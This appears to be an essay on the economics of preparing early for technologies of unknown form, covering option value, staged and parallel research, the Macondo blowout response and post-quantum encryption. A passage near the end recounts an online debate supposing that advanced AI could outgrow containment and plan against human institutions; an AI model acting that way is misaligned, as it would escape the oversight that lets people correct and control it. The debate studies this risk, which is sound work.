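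The argument depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, as the OECD points out. If the planner would learn nothing during the year, waiting would yield only 50 and building at once would be right. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

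The other argument is for cheap research that produces information. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, give the example of a seismographic test in oil exploration. The test may show whether a rig would be profitable, though it doesn't change how much oil a field holds or what it costs to extract. A company that expects to lose money by drilling can still be right to buy the test, because it will drill only if the result is good.

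The two arguments are compatible because they concern different decisions. Quasi-option value is a reason to delay the rig, and the value of information is a reason to buy the test. Together, they support studying a technology of unknown form early while delaying commitments.

The terminology, which the OECD calls confusing, makes this easy to miss. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the option value in investment theory relates to the one he and Arrow had described. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the environmental version differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although one sets a bound on the other.

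It also matters whose commitment is irreversible. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending cannot be recovered but can be delayed. This is true of a large preparation programme, so quasi-option value does count against starting one too soon. But Arrow and Fisher were writing about developing natural areas, and they concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent. The closest equivalent for a new technology is its release. Using quasi-option value only to argue against early preparation therefore overlooks the developer's decision, which may be much harder to reverse than the preparer's spending.

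### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of arriving in the period a funder cares about (p = 0.2). Researchers can already imagine a safeguard, which has a 25% chance of suiting the form the technology takes (f = 0.25). A suitable safeguard would prevent a loss of 100 (B = 100). Studying the safeguard costs 1, and completing its design costs another 10. The units could be millions of dollars.

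If a late start would achieve nothing, the early work pays only when the technology arrives in the form that suits the safeguard. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Building everything now therefore yields

0.05 × 100 − 11 = −6

A funder could instead pay for the study now, and complete the design only if the technology arrives in the right form. This yields

0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 3.5

The odds and the safeguard are the same in both cases, so the difference of 9.5 comes entirely from the cost of completion, which the first funder always pays and the second pays only one time in twenty.

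But a late start usually achieves something. Suppose a programme begun once the technology has taken shape also costs 10 and prevents a loss of 60 (L = 60). A funder who waits gets 0.2 × (60 − 10) = 10. A funder who studies first can complete the safeguard if it fits and run the late programme if it doesn't.

| What happens | Chance | Wait | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology does not arrive | 0.80 | 0 | −1 |
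| It arrives in the form that fits | 0.05 | 50 | 89 |
| It arrives in another form | 0.15 | 50 | 49 |
| Average | | 10 | 11 |

Studying first comes out ahead by 1 on average. Building everything now would yield only 1.5. The study's small advantage comes from rare cases. The study leaves the funder worse off by 1 in 95 cases out of 100 and better off by 39 in the other five.

The general formula follows from the same comparison. Let k be the cost of completing the design or running the late programme, and c the cost of the study. Studying first yields

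p × f × (B − k) + p × (1 − f) × (L − k) − c

and waiting yields

p × (L − k)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

p × f × (B − L) − c

The completion cost drops out because the funder pays it on arrival either way. This is the earlier test for early work with one important change, which is that c now covers only the study and not the whole programme. (The formula assumes that the late programme is worth running. When late effort achieves nothing, nobody pays for it, and the study gains 3.5 where the formula would give 4.)

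The study breaks even when 0.05 × (100 − L) = 1, or L = 80. If a late programme would prevent more than 80 of the 100, the funder should wait. The break-even point rises if a late programme also costs more. If the rush doubled its cost to 20, for example, the gain from studying first would rise from 1 to 1.5.

The result is just as sensitive to fit. If f falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the study's average contribution drops to 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, which is less than its cost. Studying first then yields 9.4, compared with 10 for waiting. Even if late effort achieved nothing, the study would lose 0.1. With L at 60, f must be at least 0.125 for the study to break even. So if Hanson is right that detailed research almost never fits before the technology takes shape, its option value usually won't justify doing it early, even when it is cheap.

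So far the alternative to studying now has been to do nothing until the technology arrives, but the funder could also do the study next year. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), one should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Suppose that the 20% chance of arrival is spread evenly over twenty years, at 1% a year. Delaying the study by a year loses 0.01 × 0.25 × 40 = 0.1 on average, because the technology might arrive during that year. With interest at 5%, the delay saves 0.05, so the funder should study now, though the advantage is only 0.05. If a year of outside news would let the researchers aim the study better and raise f from 0.25 to 0.26, the delay would gain a further 0.19 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.076, and the funder should wait.

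A study can therefore be better than nothing and still be too early.

### Why a losing project can be worth starting

Projects with several stages have more points at which to stop, which can make the option more valuable. Roberts and Weitzman model a project that costs money at each stage and pays off only at the end. Each stage reveals more about the final benefit, and the funder can abandon the project at any time.

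Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, illustrate the idea with a two-stage project. To add numbers to their example, suppose that the final benefit averages 10, the first stage costs 2 and the second costs 10. If the funder must commit to both stages at the start, the project loses 2 on average. But suppose that the first stage will show the benefit to be either 22 or −2, with equal chances. The funder pays 2, continues only after good news, and gets 0.5 × (22 − 10) − 2 = 4 on average. Half the time the project stops after the first stage, and the 2 spent on it brings no benefit. Weitzman and colleagues say that this money is not wasted, because the project was worth starting only with the option to stop.

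Roberts and Weitzman found that starting a project can be worthwhile even if its average final benefit is negative before subtracting research costs. Under their main assumptions, this can happen when the standard deviation of the benefit (a measure of how widely it might vary) is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. If finishing would cost 10 and the standard deviation is 20, then by their formula it is worth starting a project whose average benefit is as low as about −10. This is because the funder would foresee a negative benefit and stop before incurring it.

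When a funder can choose the order of a project's stages, Roberts and Weitzman recommend beginning with those that give the most information for their cost. Speculative researchers often do the opposite. A team that wants to design a safeguard for an unknown machine may find it more natural to begin designing than to spend a month studying whether any plausible machine would need it. That study would cost less than the design work and could show that the project is unnecessary.

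These results depend on two assumptions that fit an oil field better than an unprecedented technology. The first is that the funder knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove, and the second is that a small amount of information never changes beliefs by much. Roberts and Weitzman acknowledge that sudden breakthroughs violate the second assumption. Someone studying a technology with no prototype probably can't meet the first.

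Weitzman and colleagues applied the model to synthetic fuel from coal, which the United States was considering after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Politicians were debating a crash programme to produce one or two million barrels a day by 1990. The economists thought it better to ask whether the fuel looked promising enough to justify "taking a further look". In mid-1980 they estimated its cost at $44 a barrel, against $30 for oil. They calculated that a $10 billion programme would be worth starting if the expected gap in 1990 was $11 or less. The current gap of $14 was too wide, but it would shrink enough if oil prices rose by a few per cent a year. They recommended starting under those conditions, and dropping the programme if the results were bad or even if expectations failed to improve for some time.

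Oil prices fell during the 1980s, so the condition was not met, and by the economists' rule the government should then have stopped. But under any plan of this kind, a government might not stop when it should. The $10 billion would have built three to five full-sized plants, each with workers and a local member of Congress who might have opposed closing it. When Weitzman and colleagues recalculated the acceptable gap for a programme with no chance to stop partway, it fell by more than half in every case. A funder who is unlikely to stop in practice should therefore be much more reluctant to start.

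The model also leaves out timing, as the paper acknowledges. It can show that starting is better than dropping the idea, but not that starting now is better than starting in ten years.

### Studying several designs at once

When nobody knows which design will work best, a funder can study more than one. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the RAND Corporation, found the case for this strongest when the advance sought is large, the best design is quite uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the complete system. Nelson recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development.

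Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example that Nelson published in 1961, in which the air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. A prototype has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise, completion takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two at once, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%, and the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

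Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the air force builds up to three prototypes in series and stops at the first good one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. By these figures, the series is better than two parallel prototypes only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer adds that working in series looks better still when lessons from each attempt can improve the next.

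The atomic bomb is the famous case of parallel work. Scherer recounts that American officials began with five ways of producing material for the bomb and took four into production. The methods' apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so betting early on the favourite would have been risky.

Studying several possible forms of a technology in parallel raises the chance that at least one study will be useful. In the worked example, suppose the technology could take either of two forms, each with a 25% chance, and a study of one is useless for the other. Studying both then yields a net gain of 2, compared with 1 for studying only one. A third form with a 10% chance is not worth studying, because the study would cost 1 and contribute only 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8. The funder should keep adding studies until the next form's chance falls below 12.5%.

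Parallel study, however, requires a list of designs. Nelson's air force could name its candidates and fly them. For an unprecedented technology, experts may not agree that any candidate has even a 12.5% chance, and then studying several in parallel only increases the number of designs that fail.

### Research far from what is known

A study that fits no future design might still help later researchers find one. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) examine when such research is worth funding. They model research questions as points along a line, where neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so answering one improves people's guesses about those near it. They give the example of proteins with similar amino acid sequences, which tend to fold into similar shapes, so each known structure helps biologists predict others.

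A discovery very close to existing knowledge adds little, and one very far away leaves a wide gap in which people's guesses are still poor, so the immediate benefit is greatest at a moderate distance. Carnehl and Schneider call work beyond that distance a "moonshot". A moonshot has a smaller immediate benefit, but later researchers can work on the questions between it and existing knowledge, and they succeed more often because they have a known answer on each side. In their model, a moonshot is worthwhile if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

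The model gives some support to early theoretical work, but that support depends on later researchers filling the gap. It also assumes that everyone knows where the distant question lies on the line, which someone studying a technology of unknown form doesn't know. If engineers eventually build something quite different, the early answer may be true but irrelevant to what they need to know. Patience is also harder to justify for a funder who expects the technology within five years, because others may not have time to follow up the moonshot.

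Carnehl and Schneider add that lowering the cost of research, even to zero, is not enough to make researchers attempt moonshots, because they would still choose a question closer to what is already known. A funder also has to reward the discovery afterwards. It may struggle to promise such a reward for preparation whose success nobody can judge until the technology arrives.

### Piloting early and committing late

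*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) combines delay and inquiry in one model. A firm is deciding whether to deploy AI systems that are improving quickly. It can deploy a system now, at a cost it can't recover, or wait and decide once better systems appear. It can also run a pilot, which earns nothing immediately but teaches the firm skills it can use if it deploys later.

Greater uncertainty about future systems makes both waiting and piloting more valuable, because either way the firm can decline to deploy if the systems disappoint. Uncertainty is therefore no reason to choose one over the other. The pilot is better only if it adds more value to the later decision than it costs. In one of Tewari's illustrations, where a system installed now would capture only a fifth of future improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the installed system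 could capture four-fifths of the improvements, immediate deployment would be worth 0.358 and the firm should commit at once.

The analogy with preparation is useful but imperfect. The firm in Tewari's model can try out today's systems and learn things that will probably still matter next year, such as whether its data are in order, but nobody can pilot a safeguard on a machine that doesn't exist. The model is theoretical, with numbers chosen for illustration, and it assumes that the firm knows in advance how much the pilot will teach. Tewari also discloses that he works for an investment firm that focuses on AI.

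Most of these models treat the later stages as open to anyone who wants to continue. Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Search with Planning*, object that firms often have to pay for infrastructure, approvals and teams in advance, or pay more for them later. In their example, an oil company faces three stages of exploration and development. Securing access at the start costs 10 for one stage, 25 for two and 45 for all three. The best plan is to secure only the first stage and buy more access if the early results are poor. This yields 52.5 on average, against 42.5 for securing two stages and 25 for all three.

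Starting small is not always best in the model. Under other assumptions, the company commits broadly and then often stops early. Advance payments also change later decisions. A company that has found reserves worth 70 after two stages should go on to the third if it has already paid for access, but stop if it hasn't. An early study may therefore be of little use if nobody has kept the means to act on it.

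### What can make the option worthless

The worked example assumed that nobody else would have produced the study's result in time. But mainstream researchers may do the same work for their own reasons, as Ord warned. The study costs 1 and contributes 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average. If there is an even chance that somebody else would have reached the same result, its contribution falls to 1 and the gain disappears. This objection is weakest for questions that nobody needs answered until the technology arrives, since mainstream researchers have no reason to answer them before then.

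Knowledge can also decay while the funder waits. The people who did the study change jobs or retire, and a report is a poor substitute for a team that remembers why it rejected the obvious approach. A 50% chance that the work will be unusable by the time the technology arrives halves the study's expected contribution, just as a 50% chance that someone else would have done it does. If both apply independently, the contribution drops to 0.5, half of what the study cost. The funder could pay to keep a small team together, but at 0.1 a year this would use up the original gain of 1 within ten years. A cheaper way to preserve the knowledge is to train people in skills that they use on other problems in the meantime.

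An option is useful only if there is time to exercise it. The example assumed that completing the design after the technology arrives still prevents the full loss of 100. If completion takes so long that only 80 of the loss is still preventable, the study's expected net gain is 0.05 × (80 − 60) − 1 = 0. Serial depth, which Ord gave as a reason to start early, therefore weakens the case for committing late. If most of the steps come after the study, a funder who stops at the study and waits will still be too late. The funder can then either commit to more of the work in advance, at the risk of building the wrong thing, or accept that the study won't help.

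The probabilities for an unprecedented technology may be little better than guesses. Florio, Forte and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research, Development and Innovation Infrastructures*, faced a similar problem in valuing large scientific facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider. They assign each critical input a range of possible values and their probabilities, run the calculation many times and report the spread of results. They deliberately leave out anything nobody can measure.

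Doing this for f shows where more thought would help. Suppose the funder can't tell whether f is 0.05 or 0.45 and considers them equally likely. The average is still 0.25, so the average gain from the study is still 1, but the study gains 2.6 if f is high and loses 0.6 if it is low. Finding out which is true beforehand would save the funder 0.6 half of the time, so that inquiry is worth up to 0.3, almost a third of the cost of the study. Hanson's small group asking whether it is time yet would be doing something like this.

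But the range still rests on guesses, and people who want the study funded can make it generous. Rare, enormous benefits make the estimates even less reliable. Sornette and Zajdenweber argue that returns to research may be so uneven that their variance has no stable value, in which case the standard formula for pricing financial options fails. Lacking good data on research returns, they used cinema revenues instead. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took $868 million, almost forty times as much as the film ranked hundredth. It is a strange substitute, but they are probably right that a few large successes dominate in research too. If so, a short record of past projects is a very poor guide to the average. A funder can still use the break-even values, because it is easier to judge whether f is above or below 0.125 than to estimate it exactly.

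The most common abuse of option value is to claim, without any numbers, that a project keeps options open. Supporters can say this of almost any project, because almost any project might turn out to be useful one day. Tewari asks firms to state in advance what observable condition would turn a pilot into a deployment and what would end it. Without such a rule, he warns, a pilot can become a recurring cost. Funders of speculative research can apply the same rule. The funder in the worked example could write down that it will pay 10 to complete the safeguard if a prototype of a certain kind appears, and will drop the project if the field settles on another kind. If nobody can state such conditions, the research may still be worth doing out of curiosity or for training, but its supporters should defend it on those grounds.

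When a prototype appears, someone has to apply the rule and judge whether the old study fits it. The people best able to judge this will often be those who wrote the study, and they will have good reasons to want it to fit.

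## Contingency designs in offshore engineering

Offshore engineers often prepare contingency designs, which are designs for situations that may never occur, so that someone can build or use them quickly if they do. For example, an oil company that can't tell how soon a gas field will lose pressure may pay for the design of a compressor it doesn't yet need, and leave deck space and a pipe connection for it on the platform. The company can then start building at once if the pressure drops, and loses the design fee and some deck space if it doesn't.

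The same reasoning seems to apply to an unprecedented technology. An engineer who designs for a rare emergency accepts that it is unlikely but expects that starting late would achieve little (p is small, and L is far below B). If this is good practice for oil wells, then the possibility that a future machine will never be built is not enough reason to refuse to study it.

### From concept study to construction

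Large offshore projects usually go through four stages, and the company decides after each one whether to pay for the next. In the concept study, a small team compares several ways of doing the job and rejects the ones that look unworkable or too expensive. For a device to stop oil leaking from a well, the team might compare a dome over the leak with a valve bolted onto the wellhead. Front-end design settles the chosen concept's main dimensions, lists the major equipment and estimates the cost and schedule, so that the company can decide whether to build. Detailed design produces the drawings and specifications that a fabrication yard needs. Construction includes buying materials, building the device, testing it and installing it.

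The early stages are cheap. Shares vary widely between projects, but as a rule of thumb a concept study costs well under 1% of the total, front-end design 2% or 3%, and detailed design around 10%. On a $1 billion system, a company could finish the front-end design for perhaps $30 million and leave the rest unspent. Companies have little reason to publish designs they abandon before construction, so it is hard to say how many there are.

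Drawings remove months of argument about what to build, but someone still has to order the steel, machine the valves and test them. A company may need only the drawings if it could tolerate a delay of several months, but it has to build the device in advance if it would need it within days.

### The Macondo blowout

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was drilling it for BP. The most detailed account of the response is *Stopping the Spill*, a draft by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, based partly on confidential interviews. According to the draft, neither the industry nor the government was ready for a deepwater blowout, and it took 87 days to stop the oil.

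The wellhead lay under 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) of water. The blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves and rams, stood on top of it. Only one of the rams could cut through the drill pipe and close the well completely, and it failed to seal. Engineers tried for two weeks to work the stack with remotely operated vehicles. It took them nearly ten days to discover that a control panel they were using operated the wrong ram, because the rig's owner, Transocean, had changed the plumbing without properly recording it.

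The only other proven remedy was a relief well, which engineers drill to meet the first well deep underground. BP expected drilling one to take about 100 days. BP's exploration plan for the area named no other method of stopping a blowout.

BP therefore tried a containment dome, a large steel box that would sit over the leak and funnel oil up a pipe to a ship. The company already had several domes from shallow-water leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, so it could modify one in about ten days, whereas early reports had suggested it would need up to four weeks. On 6 May crews began lowering the 98-ton dome. Near the sea floor, methane from the well mixed with cold seawater and formed hydrates, a kind of slushy ice, which blocked the opening and made the dome so buoyant that it began floating up towards the ships. BP had planned to melt hydrates with warm water once the dome was in place,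 but it had no plan for hydrates that formed on the way down.

Using the old dome saved time, but it failed because it was built for shallow water. Its fit, f, turned out to be close to zero, even though the new leak differed from the old ones mainly in depth and flow. Experts told the commission's staff that people in the industry had widely expected the failure, although BP had described the chance of success to the Department of the Interior as "Medium/High".

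On 16 May BP pushed a four-inch tube into the broken end of the riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. The tube collected about 22,000 barrels over nine days. By later federal estimates, the well was leaking 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day (MIT Sloan, 2024), so the nine-day total was less than half a day's flow.

The next attempt, between 26 and 28 May, was a "top kill". BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the top of the well at up to 80 barrels a minute to force the oil back down, and added material such as tyre rubber and golf balls to obstruct the flow. BP's head of engineering recalled that, according to the company's modelling, the attempt was unlikely to succeed if more than 15,000 barrels a day were escaping. The official estimate at the time was 5,000. Bud's Offshore Energy's *macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021), drawing on an analysis from Louisiana State University,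 attributes the failure to mud that was too light and pumped too slowly.

BP's explanation for the failure of the top kill may have delayed the end of the spill. BP had told the government that if the top kill failed, it might fit a second blowout preventer on top of the first and close the well. But it now suspected that pressure-relief disks in the well's casing had collapsed and let the mud escape sideways. If so, closing the top could drive oil through the surrounding rock and up through the seabed, where containing it would be nearly impossible. BP and the government therefore set aside the plan to close the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later concluded that the top kill had more likely failed because the flow was too strong. The engineers therefore lacked a reliable flow measurement as well as equipment, and even with a finished device in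 a warehouse, they would still have had to work out whether it was safe to use.

Collection went better. BP had built seven "top hats", smaller caps for the different connections it might find after cutting off the riser. On 3 June it installed one, this time injecting methanol to prevent hydrates, and within five days the top hat was collecting nearly 15,000 barrels a day. BP also began building a free-standing riser system on 15 May to carry oil to another ship. The system started on 12 July and ran for two days. On 15 July BP closed the well with a capping stack, a set of valves that engineers attach to the top of a leaking well, and never needed a second free-standing riser.

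BP did all this with almost unlimited money. When its teams needed something from a machine shop with a queue, one contractor recalled, "they bought the machine shop". Different teams worked on different remedies at the same time, and competitors sent help. This fits poorly with Hanson's view that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources. However, in under three months BP developed and used equipment that nobody had ready in April, so late effort still had a substantial benefit. NOIA (2013), an association of offshore companies, lists other techniques that came out of the response, including a way to inject dispersant at the source of a leak and a containment system that ships could quickly disconnect from before a hurricane.

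Expertise was harder to obtain than equipment. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had at most four or five people in Houston to oversee BP. Two of its employees said that if the government took over the response, they would hire a major oil company to run it. The scientists the government brought in spent most of May learning enough deepwater engineering to challenge BP's plans. This episode fits Dai's argument for having trained people in place before a crisis.

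Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped before the well was closed, though BP argued that this government total was 20% to 50% too high. BP had spent over $3 billion by early July, according to *Beyond Petroleum* (2010), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The National Commission put the eventual cost of containing the blowout and dealing with its damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

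### What the industry built afterwards

While the oil was still flowing, Vikram Rao, a former chief technology officer of the oil-services company Halliburton, argued that fixing the causes of the accident would not be enough. Big accidents come from rare combinations of failures, and the next combination may be different. Rao wanted the industry to study every alternative for a line of defence beyond the blowout preventer, then build the best one and keep it ready. This advice is attractive because a cap can fit many different accidents. Its designers don't need to know whether bad cement or a faulty valve will cause the blowout, because the oil comes out of the well either way.

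In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell agreed to set up the Marine Well Containment Company and initially committed $1 billion to it. The company had an interim system ready by February 2011 and the full version in January 2015. A group of 24 deepwater operators formed a separate consortium, now called HWCG, whose plan uses the Q4000 and the Helix Producer, two vessels that had helped at Macondo. Using such vessels is cheaper than building a dedicated fleet because they can do paid work between emergencies, which also keeps their crews in practice.

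Companies now have to arrange this access before they drill. The regulation that FindLaw reproduces requires an operator to be able to deploy whatever it would need to regain control of its well, such as a capping stack, a containment dome or a "cap-and-flow" system, which carries oil to ships when a cap can't safely hold all of it. The operator must also calculate whether closing the well would force oil out through the seabed, assuming the well is full of oil and gas with nothing blocking the flow. BP and the government had to consider that question during the crisis. Doing the calculation beforehand costs far less than a capping stack and could save weeks.

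The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), one of the successors to the old regulator, refuses drilling permits to companies that can't show they have access to the equipment. For exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the government proposed in 2015 that a capping stack should be able to arrive within 24 hours and the heavier equipment within seven days. BSEE (2016) brought together scattered general requirements, including those for subsea containment, and a 2019 rule revised them. The industry also began work on a recommended practice for capping stacks in 2011 (Energy Tomorrow, 2012).

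It is less clear how well the equipment would perform today, because no blowout like Macondo has yet tested it. The National Academies' *Energy Transition and Systemic Risk Management in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2023) describes a growing number of deep wells with high pressures and temperatures. It also notes that large companies are selling early deepwater platforms to smaller firms, most of which know shallow water well but have limited experience in deep water. A cap that suited the wells of 2011 may not suit all of the newer ones, and its new users may have had less practice with it, so a contingency design needs upkeep as the wells and their operators change.

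### The standing cost and the loss

Whether a $1 billion system pays for itself depends on how likely a blowout is. A blowout can cost tens of billions of dollars, but comparing the system's price with that loss overstates its value, because the companies pay for the system whether or not a well blows out, and even a perfect response would prevent only part of the damage.

Suppose each day cut from a large spill saves $200 million. An 87-day spill would then cost about $17 billion, plus losses that don't depend on how long the oil flows, which is consistent with a total in the "tens of billions". Equipment that costs $1 billion comes to about $80 million a year when spread over 20 years at 5% interest, and upkeep might add another $70 million a year. Suppose this equipment closes a well in 20 days, 67 days sooner. A front-end design alone might save 20 days and cost $30 million, or about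 $4 million a year if engineers have to redo it every decade.

| Preparation | Cost per year | Days saved | Loss avoided in a blowout | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings only | $4 million | 20 | $4 billion | 0.1% |
| Equipment ready for use | $150 million | 67 | $13.4 billion | 1.1% |
| Extra gain from equipment over drawings | $146 million | 47 | $9.4 billion | 1.6% |

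On these assumptions, drawings pay for themselves if such a blowout happens more often than once in a thousand years. Also building the equipment is worthwhile only if one happens more often than about once in 64 years. The Gulf had one such blowout in its first few decades of deepwater drilling, a rate that would justify both, though a single event is a poor basis for estimating a frequency. The figures for days saved and upkeep are guesses, but drawings would remain the better value under most reasonable alternatives, unless they saved hardly any time.

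Pooling also helps justify the expense. Any particular well is very unlikely to blow out, and no company would spend $1 billion to protect one well. But a single containment system can cover every well within reach, so the companies share the cost and the system is more likely to be needed. Someone preparing for a technology that will arrive once, in one form, can't spread the cost this way. The nearest equivalent is work that would be useful for several different technologies.

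### How far the comparison goes

Offshore practice gives good support for cheap early designs and for funding a project in stages. It also suggests raising f by influencing the form of the technology, which research alone can't do. BP needed seven top hats because it didn't know which connection it would face. If every wellhead has a standard connection, one cap can fit them all. Developers of a new technology could similarly agree on a standard way to inspect it or shut it down, which later safeguards could then use. They would have to agree before their designs diverged, which is a reason to start early even if most of the safeguards have to wait.

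The comparison is weaker as evidence about f, because Macondo was not unprecedented in the relevant sense. It surprised the companies and the regulator, but engineers knew the physics of oil, gas and water under pressure, had drawings of the wellhead and had dealt with blowouts before. In 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in about 50 metres of water off Mexico and leaked for almost ten months, releasing over three million barrels. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout Disaster* concluded that BP and its contractors could have prevented the accident by following existing guidelines. Even with this knowledge, BP brought a dome that didn't work at the new depth, so people designing for a machine that nobody has described should expect to do worse.

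Large offshore spills are too rare to provide much data, so *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* proposes studying near misses, as nuclear regulators have done for 30 years. This method can't be applied to a technology that doesn't exist yet, because it has had no near misses.

People in AI disagree about how much safety practice to borrow from other engineers. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other professional fields would be enough, and that rejecting them wholesale was a very foolish mistake. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, which is partly a reply to him, jokes that almost nobody who works on aligning AGI thinks the most important task is to write a specification. This is an obstacle to copying offshore practice, which relies on clear specifications. A capping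 stack must hold a certain pressure on a certain connection, and a test can show whether it does. Specifying what a safeguard on an unknown machine must do may be most of the work of designing it.

Offshore operators also have a strong reason to prepare, because they pay for much of the damage from a spill, and BP's bill for its 2010 spill was enormous. Yet the risk of such a bill had not persuaded the industry to build a deepwater containment system before then. It built one only after the spill, when the government had halted new deepwater drilling. Leaving preparation to developers would probably work even less well if their technology could do more damage than the company is worth, because the company could not pay for the excess and would have less reason than BP to prevent it.

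Another weakness of cheap designs is that people can mistake a document for a capability. The oil companies did have emergency plans. In the RSIS commentary, Bill Durodié points out that the plans of BP and three other large companies promised to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf of Mexico. He argues that companies often write such plans to be seen preparing, and that only real problems teach people how to respond. The first claim seems right, but it applies less to an engineering drawing, which another engineer can check, than to a general promise to respond. The second claim is too strong, because a company can, for example, do the calculation about oil escaping through the seabed before it drills.

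### When people can't just try it

Some people arguing about AI share Durodié's faith in learning from real problems. In an online debate about pausing AI development, one participant suspected that history contains no example of long preparation for a technology, because preparing for a need that nobody has yet brings no return. The participant gave the example of phones and game consoles. Their encryption is sound, but hackers keep getting in through mistakes in its implementation. The participant argued that twenty years of research before release would not have found these mistakes, so companies do better to release a product, see how it fails and fix it.

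Another participant accepted much of this. When people can try something, they usually do, because they learn faster that way than by preparing. In 1769 the French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes. Long preparation makes sense only when a failure could spread without limit, so that nobody gets a second attempt. The participant thought advanced AI might be such a case, and added that the lack of earlier examples proves little, because such a failure would leave no survivors to describe it.

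The sceptic replied that no AI model had shown any sign of being impossible to contain, and that people could always add more layers of protection, much as they put thicker shielding around a stronger radioactive source. The other participant answered that adding layers works only if AI systems don't become overwhelmingly powerful before people can make them reliably safe. If they do, containment will stop working at about the time it becomes necessary. The two agreed about most of the logic but disagreed about how fast the danger would grow compared with the protection.

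The defender of preparation also argued that the uncertainty doesn't matter. If preparation is useful in general, a powerful AI could also use it to plan carefully before acting against people, so people need to prepare. If preparation is useless, such an AI is less dangerous and people can do without it. But preparation may help one side much more than the other. An AI system planning to act against human institutions could study them in detail, whereas people preparing for it now don't know its design. In that case people would have a great need to prepare, but their preparations still might not work.

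The same participant said that basic science and pure mathematics prepare people for developments they can't imagine. Number theorists studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them for encryption. This is a fair answer to the claim that people never prepare for needs they don't have. But it supports funding basic science broadly more than it supports any particular project on an unknown technology, because the number theorists were not trying to prepare for computers and could not have said which of their results would matter.

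Macondo falls between the two positions. The damage had a limit, if only because the reservoir held about 110 million barrels, and BP did learn by trying. Hydrates ruined the dome in early May, and less than four weeks later BP used methanol to keep them out of the top hat. About 1.5 million barrels leaked in between, which was bad enough to justify preparing in advance, even though BP could recover from each failed attempt. Long preparation can therefore be worthwhile even when failure can still be contained. But it would have been worthwhile at Macondo partly because engineers could have tested methanol, caps and connections beforehand, on wells they already knew how to build.

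## Preparing for a function when the form is unknown

The engineers at Macondo knew what an oil well looked like, but the dome they brought to contain the leak didn't work. Cryptographers can't describe the quantum computer that may break today's encryption, but they have probably prepared for it better because they know which mathematical problems it will solve and can stop relying on them. Vaccine researchers know less about the next pandemic virus, but it will probably have relatives they can study now. Safety rules for molecular nanotechnology were written around 2000 with detailed designs available, but nobody has built the machines.

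### What a quantum computer will break

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret while a stranger listens. RSA, one widely used system, depends on the fact that anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time.

Shor's 1994 algorithm finds a number's prime factors by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length, or 2, gives 49. The numbers on either side are 48 and 50, and the largest factors they share with 15 are 3 and 5. An RSA key typically uses a number of about 600 digits, and an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of its pattern. A large quantum computer could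 find it quickly. A similar method breaks the other public-key systems in common use.

These steps are the same whether engineers make the qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions or single atoms. Suppose each design has a one-in-three chance of being the first to work. A countermeasure that worked only against superconducting machines would have an f of a third, while encryption that avoids the vulnerable problems has an f close to one. Shor's algorithm also limits how much encryption has to be replaced. NIST, the US standards agency, believes its approved symmetric methods, in which both sides already share a key, remain strong enough if they offer at least 128 bits of security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

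### When to replace the encryption

An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Mosca (2015) therefore argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems for long-term secrets should move to new encryption before other systems. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* sets out his rule that an organisation should start now if the years its data must stay secret plus the years the upgrade will take exceed the years until such a computer arrives.

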